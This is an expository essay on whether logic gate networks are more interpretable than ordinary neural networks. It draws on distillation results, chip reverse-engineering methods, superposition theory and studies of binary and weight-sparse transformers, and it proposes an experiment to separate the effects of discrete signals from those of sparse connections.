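The 2026 paper *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* trains logic networks to imitate ordinary neural networks. The teacher, an ordinary network with three layers of 128 neurons, learns the task first. The student, a logic network, then learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities for each class. These probabilities contain more information than a label, since the teacher might give 70% to one class and 25% to another.

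The paper reports gains of up to 15.55 percentage points, on the liver table, but its average results suggest a smaller effect. Across the same 20 tables, the logic networks average 76.9% without a teacher and between 76.4% and 77.9% with the four versions of the method. The teachers average 85.5%. The larger gains therefore depend on choosing the best of the four versions for each table.

Distillation produces rules that a person can read, but how far they describe the teacher is an open question. They can explain the teacher only if the student agrees with it, and the paper measures only whether each is correct. On three tables the best student was more accurate than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on some cases. The paper concludes that distillation does more than transfer the teacher's decisions.

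The paper traces one decision in full. Its network for hepatitis C uses four of twelve features, which include blood measurements, and has a balanced accuracy of 93.63%. For one patient, it counted eight votes for disease and seven for healthy. The eight votes came from the patient having a level of the enzyme ALP above 40.62, AST below 55.09 and GGT below 36.22.

This account is exact but omits the seven votes against disease, and one fewer vote for disease would have removed the majority. A doctor might also ask why low AST and GGT count towards disease, when liver damage usually raises both. This problem is much easier to notice in the rules than in the teacher's weights, but the rules alone don't show whether the pattern reflects the disease or a quirk of the data.

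The rules are also unstable. On a tabular pancreatic cancer dataset, the networks of Yue and Jha used 59 operations on average and reached 59.6%. When the 2026 paper trained the same type of network without a teacher, its best network used 3,043 operations and reached 56.35%. The second network would give an analyst far more to explain, even though it scored slightly lower.

Much of the readability in these examples comes from the inputs. A doctor can interpret "ALP above 40.62" without looking at any gates. An input to an image network, such as "the pixel in row 14, column 9 is dark", means almost nothing until the gates combine it with many others.

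### How engineers find components in a chip

Engineers who reverse-engineer chips face a similar problem, because a single wire usually means little, and they solve it by looking for standard parts. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) combines several methods into one program that identifies components such as adders, counters and memories in an unlabelled netlist.

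For every gate, the program lists groups of at most six signals that fully determine the gate's output. It typically finds 15 to 35 groups per gate. Each group gives a small Boolean function, which the program compares with a library. For example, a gate that outputs 1 when at least two of three signals are 1 may be the carry of a full adder.

A single match is weak evidence, so the program looks for copies connected in a regular way. If each copy's output feeds the next, they probably form an adder. If all the copies share one input, they may form a selector, which uses a control signal to choose between two numbers. The wires on either side of the selector then probably belong to the same number, or word.

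The program uses known words to find others. It gives every bit of a known word the symbol D, meaning "some value", and sets a few control signals to 0 or 1. An AND of D and 1 gives D, while an AND of D and 0 gives 0. If every wire in a group further along the circuit carries D or its inverse, the word has moved there intact.

The program identified 45% to 93% of the gates in eight designs, which ranged from 896 to 14,291 gates. It did best on a small processor with many repeated parts and worst on a voting machine. According to Subramanyan and colleagues, the smaller designs contain a larger share of irregular control logic, which is hard to identify automatically.

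### Seven methods and what they assume

The table covers seven hardware methods. Subramanyan and colleagues tested theirs only on human-designed circuits, so several entries in the last column are inferences from how learned netlists are built.

| Method | What it assumes | Does a learned netlist satisfy it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-logic removal | Gates that copy, stay constant or never reach an output can go | Yes | Tested: 22 gates to 5 for the checkerboard |
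| Simulation | The analyst can supply realistic inputs | Yes, the training data will do | Tested: signal probabilities in eXpLogic |
| Equivalence checking | There is a second circuit to compare with | Only if someone writes down a candidate explanation or has another version of the network | Partly tested: solvers have handled formulas with two copies of an LGN, up to 900 gates each |
| Word recovery | The bits of a number pass through identical gates with shared control signals | At the input encoding and the final counters, but probably not between them | Inference |
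| Matching known components | The designer used standard parts | For counters, yes. For trained gates, there is no list of standard parts | Inference |
| Partitioning | The circuit consists of modules with few wires between them | In part. Shallow networks can be split by class | Tested on two layers, inference for deeper networks |
| State-machine extraction | Storage elements hold a small number of states that control the rest | Most LGNs have no storage. In recurrent ones, the designer already knows which bits are stored | Inference |

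The first three methods carry over well because they don't depend on how a designer thinks. Dead-logic removal is especially useful on LGNs, since so many trained gates only copy an input. But it makes a circuit smaller without explaining what the remaining gates do. The learned Game of Life circuit would still be unexplained if it shrank to 26 gates with unfamiliar wiring.

Word recovery is likely to fail in the trained layers because a control signal there is unlikely to reach enough gates. A selector for one pair of bits takes three gates, and its control signal feeds two of them, so choosing between two 32-bit numbers requires a control signal that feeds 64 gates. In the original LGN with equally wide layers, a wire feeds two gates on average, which is enough to control a selector for one bit. Gates that copy their input can spread a signal further, but nothing in training favors spreading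 it to 32 parallel selectors.

The vote counters are the components that the program could find. Subramanyan and colleagues included a check for population counters, their name for circuits that compute a popcount. The check worked on artificial examples, but none of their chips contained such a circuit. An analyst could label every counter in an LGN, covering nearly half of some circuits, without learning anything about the trained part.

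In a binarized network, the program might identify almost the entire circuit as counters. The analyst would then have recovered only the weights and thresholds, which anyone with the trained network already had, and would still need to interpret the network.

Partitioning also becomes harder with depth. The two-layer networks of Wormald and colleagues have 5,010 gates, but their ten subcircuits contain about 7,300 in total because they share gates. A typical first-layer gate belongs to the subcircuits of about two digits. In a six-layer LGN with 64,000 gates per layer, each class has 6,400 output gates. The cone of gates feeding them can double in width with each layer back, to 12,800, 25,600 and 51,200 gates, and by the second layer it probably covers most of the layer. Splitting the network by class would then separate only the last few layers. The input-anchored networks described earlier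 are an exception, because every hidden gate in them leads to a single output.

Convolutional LGNs divide into more useful parts, since the same kernel appears at every position in the image. Finding such copies would be a major step in analyzing a chip, but here the training program already lists them. The analyst still has to work out what each kernel detects.

### Knowing what to look for

Subramanyan and colleagues also analysed a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 logic elements. They removed buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that cancel out, which left 168,730. At that size, the searches for counters and shift registers still ran out of time. But the chip's datasheet listed seven cores with a separate reset input for each, so they split the chip mostly by following each reset signal to the storage elements it controls.

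After the split, the program ran in a little over two hours and identified 62 to 88% of the gates in each core. The display core contained a structure of more than 12,000 gates for reading the screen memory, and an algorithm written for that design found it.

*HAWKEYE*, by Leander, Paar and colleagues, needs no datasheet, but it searches only for circuits for symmetric cryptography, such as the AES cipher. Such a cipher stores a block of bits, its state, and repeatedly scrambles it. For security, the state should affect only itself and the encrypted output. Nearly all symmetric ciphers have this property, and *HAWKEYE* relies on it to find them.

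The program starts at a storage element and finds all the storage elements that its value can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. If the group grows to at least 40 elements and then stops growing, the program reports a possible cipher. To keep the encrypted output from confusing the search, it follows only elements that share the same control signals, or groups whose members all influence each other. In one AES circuit, a bit of the state reached 32 elements after one step, 128 after two and still 128 after three. These 128 elements were the 128-bit AES state.

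On Earl Grey, an open-source security chip, the program searched 424,341 gates in 44.3 seconds. It returned 25 candidates, 12 of which were cryptographic or closely related circuits, including all the major ciphers. The false alarms included counters, error-correcting codes and state machines, which also feed their own stored bits. The program missed several copies of the PRINCE cipher that the designers had laid out without storage between rounds, because these lacked the property it searches for.

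For the main cipher, the program also extracted the S-boxes, small tables that scramble a few bits at a time, and matched them against a database of known S-boxes, which identified the cipher as AES. With an unknown cipher, the database would have no match, and a person would have to take over.

On an LGN without memory, this search would return nothing, because it starts from storage elements and there are none. The main obstacle is that no one knows a property that a learned "digit detector" must have, comparable to the requirement that a cipher's state stay separate from the rest of the chip. The task description, "tell ten digits apart", doesn't specify any parts. Size would be a lesser problem because the search is fast, even though the largest CIFAR-10 network has 61 million gates.

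An analyst could instead guess what the parts compute and test each guess. Image networks often contain edge and curve detectors. A kernel reads few enough bits that a program could write out its truth table and compare it with a library of edge detectors, much as HAWKEYE compares S-boxes with its database. This is an inference, not a reported result. Random wiring would complicate the comparison because each kernel reads an arbitrary selection of bits from its window, but a match could still be checked on every input. In the first layer, those inputs are pixels. In later layers, they are the outputs of other kernels, which the analyst would have to explain first.

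## Whether continuous values are what makes networks hard to interpret

If continuous values were the main reason why neural networks are hard to understand, a trained netlist should be much easier to explain than an ordinary network that does the same task. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Ordinary networks are hard to read because features share units, because each unit connects to very many others, and because every short explanation leaves part of the computation unexplained.
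2. Networks of gates have none of these problems.
3. The difference in difficulty between the two therefore measures the cost of continuous values.

Logic gate networks have two-valued signals, but they also have far fewer connections per unit than ordinary networks. If they are easier to interpret, that doesn't show that continuous values were the obstacle, because the smaller number of connections could be the reason. Using gates also doesn't remove every obstacle to interpretation, because features can still share units.

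### What an explanation leaves out

The best example in favour of gates is the five-gate checkerboard circuit, which a person can understand completely. Someone who took apart an ordinary network trained on the checkerboard could probably recover the outline of its algorithm. But this would take longer, and they could not rule out further computation in the part the outline omits.

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. The sum never quite equals the activations, and the difference, which researchers can measure, may contain part of the computation. A netlist has no numerical error of this kind.

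However, the weights of an ordinary network also describe it exactly. The leftover appears when an analyst replaces that description with a shorter one, and the same happens with gates. For example, the one-line account of the adder's sum digit was wrong for one input in eight. On a small enough netlist, a solver can find the inputs on which such an account fails. This makes it easier to check explanations, but it doesn't help an analyst find them.

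### Eight features in three bits

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), superposition makes it difficult to interpret single neurons and to predict the effect of changing one feature. A wire that carries only 0 or 1 might seem unable to represent several features.

Suppose a layer of gates has to record which one of eight languages a text is in. It could use eight wires, one per language, but three are enough.

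| Language | b1 | b2 | b3 | Formula that recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¬b1 ∧ ¬b2 ∧ ¬b3 |
| Danish | 0 | 0 | 1 | ¬b1 ∧ ¬b2 ∧ b3 |
| Dutch | 0 | 1 | 0 | ¬b1 ∧ b2 ∧ ¬b3 |
| English | 0 | 1 | 1 | ¬b1 ∧ b2 ∧ b3 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 | b1 ∧ ¬b2 ∧ ¬b3 |
| German | 1 | 0 | 1 | b1 ∧ ¬b2 ∧ b3 |
| Greek | 1 | 1 | 0 | b1 ∧ b2 ∧ ¬b3 |
| Polish | 1 | 1 | 1 | b1 ∧ b2 ∧ b3 |

No single bit represents a language. The bit b3 is 1 for Danish, English, German and Polish, and an analyst who examined it alone would find a unit that responds to four languages with no evident connection. Each language is an AND of three literals, and twelve gates recover all eight. Four gates compute the combinations of b1 and b2, and eight combine those with b3.

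The definition of superposition in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also requires a layer to represent its features linearly, and the three-bit code comes close to this. For example, b1 − b2 + b3 − 1, with negative results replaced by 0, equals 1 for German and 0 for the other seven languages. An ordinary neuron could therefore read the German feature in the same way as it reads features that share continuous activations.

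The bits would be the real features, and the languages combinations of them, if each bit had a meaning of its own, such as "Germanic", which covers Danish, Dutch, English and German. But there are 40,320 ways to assign the codes to the languages, or 840 if we ignore the order of the bits and whether each is inverted, and few of these would give all three bits a meaning. Training might favour some of the few, since a later gate that uses "Germanic" could then read it directly from one bit, but this isn't guaranteed.

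*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes superposition as permitted by an architecture rather than inevitable in deep networks. The example shows that logic gates permit it. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often trained logic gate networks store features this way.

### Several features at once

The three-bit code depends on having one active feature at a time. If a text mixes Danish (001) and Dutch (010) and the circuit combines their codes with OR, the result is 011, which is English. Codes for several active features need more room. Take nine wires, arranged in a square:

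```
a  b  c
d  e  f
g  h  i
```

For example, nine wires labeled a to i can form a three-by-three grid in which each of twelve features turns on three wires. Three features use the rows, three use the columns, and six use the diagonals, which wrap around at the edges: aei, bfg, cdh, ceg, afh and bdi. A feature counts as active when all three of its wires are on.

Any two of these sets of three share at most one wire. Two active features can therefore turn on at most two of the three wires of any other feature, so all twelve readings are correct. Each wire belongs to four features. The code can fail with three active features. If they are the three rows, for example, they turn on all nine wires and make every feature look active. As in ordinary superposition, the arrangement works only if features are sparse.

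Adler and Shavit (2024) use a random version of this code in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They give each feature a random set of units and add up the sets of the active features. To read a feature, they average over its units and check whether the result exceeds ½. If the features only need to be stored, their number can grow exponentially with the number of units.

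### Computing with shared units

A network also has to compute new features from stored ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair among m Boolean features. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0, so its output is positive only when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features 3 and 8 approximates "feature 3 AND feature 8". Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and only one is also connected to feature 14. If only features 3 and 14 are active, that neuron outputs 1 and the other 19 output 0. The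 average is 0.05, close to the correct answer of 0. If features 3 and 8 are both active, all 20 neurons output at least 1.

This construction doesn't need continuous values. A neuron with weights of 0 and 1 and a two-valued output can compute a cardinality constraint such as "at least two of these inputs are true." A popcount and a comparison can replace the average.

Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed to compute the pairwise ANDs of m features grows only as a power of log m, if few features are active at once. The result concerns very large m. The proof uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸, which for 1,000 features is about five million, more than one neuron per pair. For deep networks, they add layers that correct accumulated errors. A fully connected network of width d can then imitate a sparse Boolean circuit of width d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A wide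 layer with random weights also lets one read off the pairwise ANDs, so being able to read a feature from a network does not show that the network uses it.

Training provides some evidence too. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines a toy network on the pairwise-AND task and finds that it uses dense circuits only when its inputs are sparse enough. Adler and Shavit send both inputs of each AND to the same random group of neurons, and report that later work found this arrangement in small networks trained by gradient descent.

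Adler and Shavit also prove a lower limit on a network's size. Their proof makes no assumption about how the network computes, so it applies to netlists. Suppose a network must be able to learn any list of 1,000 ANDs, each combining two of 1,000 features. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so there are about 2^18,900 such lists. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least about 18,900 bits.

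A dense layer reaches this number easily, because n neurons with n inputs have n² weights. At one bit per weight, 138 neurons would hold enough information for 1,000 features, though Adler and Shavit's construction is somewhat larger. In a netlist, each gate needs four bits for its function and roughly 20 for its two input wires, which gives a minimum of a little over 700 gates. The obvious circuit uses 1,000, one per AND, so sharing gates could save at most about a quarter.

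This count suggests that sharing units between features is much less useful in a logic gate network than in an ordinary one, because a logic gate network has few connections. Binary weights don't remove the benefit of superposition, since a densely connected binarized network still has n² weights per layer, and Adler and Shavit show that their construction needs only a constant number of bits per weight on average.

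All of this theory concerns Boolean features that are rarely active together. Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of active features. Hänni and colleagues say that real networks may well contain features that take more than two values or are active most of the time.

### Labels and size

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that logical and probabilistic models look readable mainly because people have labelled their variables. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and a sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Replacing the labels with random strings would not change the model's calculations, but a reader could no longer tell what the model is about.

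Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world. Someone who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it responds to trees, which is no easier than checking a neuron. The trained networks described earlier fit his argument. The hepatitis rules were readable because their inputs had names, while the gates of the learned Game of Life circuit remain unexplained.

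A commenter objects that the essay's title is too strong. A logical model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense.

Sceptics of logic gate networks similarly argue that a network with millions of gates needs a description at a higher level than the single gate, just as a large neural network needs one above the single neuron. At one minute per gate, reading the smallest CIFAR-10 network of the original method, which has 48,000 gates, would take 800 hours. Reading the largest of the later convolutional networks, which has 61 million, would take more than a century. A gate is simpler than a neuron, but a logic gate network usually needs far more units to reach the same accuracy.

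Supporters reply that, besides labelling the parts, an analyst has to know how they affect each other, and that sparse connections with exact rules make this easier. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) redesigns the feed-forward layers of a transformer so that each unit is an AND, or an AND-NOT, of two operands. The rule for combining the operands is readable by design, but only a small subset of the operands are directly readable. Most are directions that involve many neurons and have no single meaning. The result gives both sides some support, since the logical form made the connections clear but left most of the labelling undone.

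### Binary weights with dense connections

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) tested whether discrete weights lead to more readable algorithms. The task was to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Earlier work had found that a small ordinary transformer instead uses what researchers call the clock algorithm. It represents 100 as a rotation by 100/113 of a full turn and 50 as a rotation by 50/113. Together these make 150/113 of a turn, which ends in the same position as 37/113. The network does this at several rotation speeds at once and picks the answer that fits best.

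Li expected that weights of −1 and +1 might push the network towards the simpler discrete method, but they did not. The binary transformer's embedding, the table that turns each number into a list of activations, showed the same periodic patterns as the full-precision network's, with a few dominant frequencies. It was also noisier, and simple formulas with one frequency explained the binary network's neurons less well. Results with ternary weights fell in between. Li concludes that the discrete networks were, if anything, less interpretable.

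Li's experiment binarized the weights but not the activations, and the embedding and output layers stayed continuous because Li could not train the network with binary weights there. The network could still have learned the rotation method because of these continuous values. The analysis also used tools developed for the full-precision algorithm, which may make any other algorithm look like noise, and Li does not establish exactly which algorithm the binary network learned. Still, Li argues that restricting the weights is unlikely by itself to produce a fundamentally different algorithm, because a full-precision network can already use weights of −1 and +1, and gradient descent trains both kinds of network.

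### Continuous values with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the opposite change. They trained small transformers on Python code with almost all the weights set to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The remaining weights and the activations kept continuous values.

They then took 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when the activation of each unit outside that part was replaced with its average. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections in the sparse models as in dense models with the same overall error in predicting code. When they removed only the small part, performance on the task collapsed.

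The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. The average is 0.1 when two of 20 tokens (pieces of text) are opening brackets, but only 0.02 when two of 100 are. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. Readability requires an explanation that predicts behaviour on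 new inputs, and this one did, although every signal in the circuit was continuous.

In the bracket circuit, a single signal carries an average whose size represents the depth of nesting. Gao and colleagues list such features as a limitation, because an explanation has to cover their magnitude as well as when they are active. In a netlist, the same average would take several wires and a set of adders, and an analyst would first have to discover that the wires represent one number. For this feature, a continuous value is probably easier to read than bits.

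Even with sparsity, some concepts in the more complex circuits involved several units that also did other things. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of similar ability.

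Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights across a model's whole range of text. They set one weight to zero, found the positions where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that identifies those positions. The program counts as an explanation if the weight matters where the program returns "true" and hardly matters elsewhere. For example, if restoring the weight only at the identified positions undoes 90% of the increase in error caused by removing it, and restoring it only at the other positions undoes 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. The threshold for passing was 0.75, and a program could return "true" at no more than half of all positions.

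The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strict test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

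The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture and both use continuous values, so they give the best available comparison of sparse and dense connections. Sparsity raised the share of weights that passed the strict test by a factor of six, and the share that passed the looser test by a factor of about two. Part of the gap may arise because about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so each remaining weight matters more, whereas few weights in the dense models had a large effect. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test, and passing it shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

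### Several logical explanations for one network

A network with continuous values can be read as many different logic circuits, a difficulty that gates avoid. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for every way to explain it as a logic circuit. They found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly. Each part had, on average, about 536 interpretations in which every neuron stands for a logic gate and the gates agree with the activations. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they also found 159 ways to locate them in the network, all of which passed a standard test that changes internal values and compares the effects.

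Many of these interpretations arise because the analyst has to turn continuous activations into bits. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 for input 00, 0.4 for 01 and 10, and 0.9 for 11. If activations above 0.25 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate, and if only those above 0.6 do, it is an AND gate. Both readings may be consistent with the rest of the network, and the choices multiply from layer to layer. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

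In a netlist the cut is already fixed, so each gate has one truth table and this source of ambiguity disappears. That is the strongest evidence that continuous values matter. But the other sources remain, because a circuit with redundant gates can contain several parts that each do the task, and an analyst can group the gates into higher-level components in more than one way. The amount of ambiguity in learned netlists is unknown, because Méloux and colleagues tested only ordinary networks.

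Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations. The number fell as tasks were added, up to four, and then levelled off. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether having several explanations is a problem, since one that correctly predicts and controls behaviour may be useful even if others do too.

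### The experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what continuous values cost, one has to change them while keeping the connections, size and task the same. Four kinds of network cover the combinations:

| | Dense connections | Sparse connections |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous signals | Ordinary network | Weight-sparse network |
| Two-valued signals | Binarized network | Logic gate or truth-table network |

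The most informative comparison is in the sparse column, between two versions of a network built from the small neurons of *LogicNets*, each with about six inputs. In one version every neuron would output a single bit, so its behaviour would fit in a truth table, and in the other it would output a real number. The neurons, wiring and training data would otherwise be the same. This would be fairer than comparing a weight-sparse transformer with a logic gate network, since those differ in many other ways. A second pair with dense connections would show whether the effect of discrete signals depends on the number of connections.

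The two-valued version would probably be less accurate at the same size, so researchers would have to train both versions at several sizes and compare them at equal size and again at equal accuracy. They would also need a measure of readability that works for both. They could give people or language models a description of each network and test how well they predict its outputs on new inputs, as Efe and colleagues did with versions of a controller. As a second measure, they could count the consistent explanations, as Méloux and colleagues did. The inputs should have the same labels in every version, or no labels in any.

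No one appears to have run this experiment. Li compared binary and continuous weights in a dense network and found that binary weights didn't make it easier to read. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared sparse and dense connections, keeping the signals continuous, and found that the sparse network was easier to read. This suggests that dense connections are a larger obstacle than continuous values. The evidence is limited because Li studied one toy task and kept the activations continuous. The conclusion would be wrong if the two-valued version of the *LogicNets* pair turned out to be much easier to explain.
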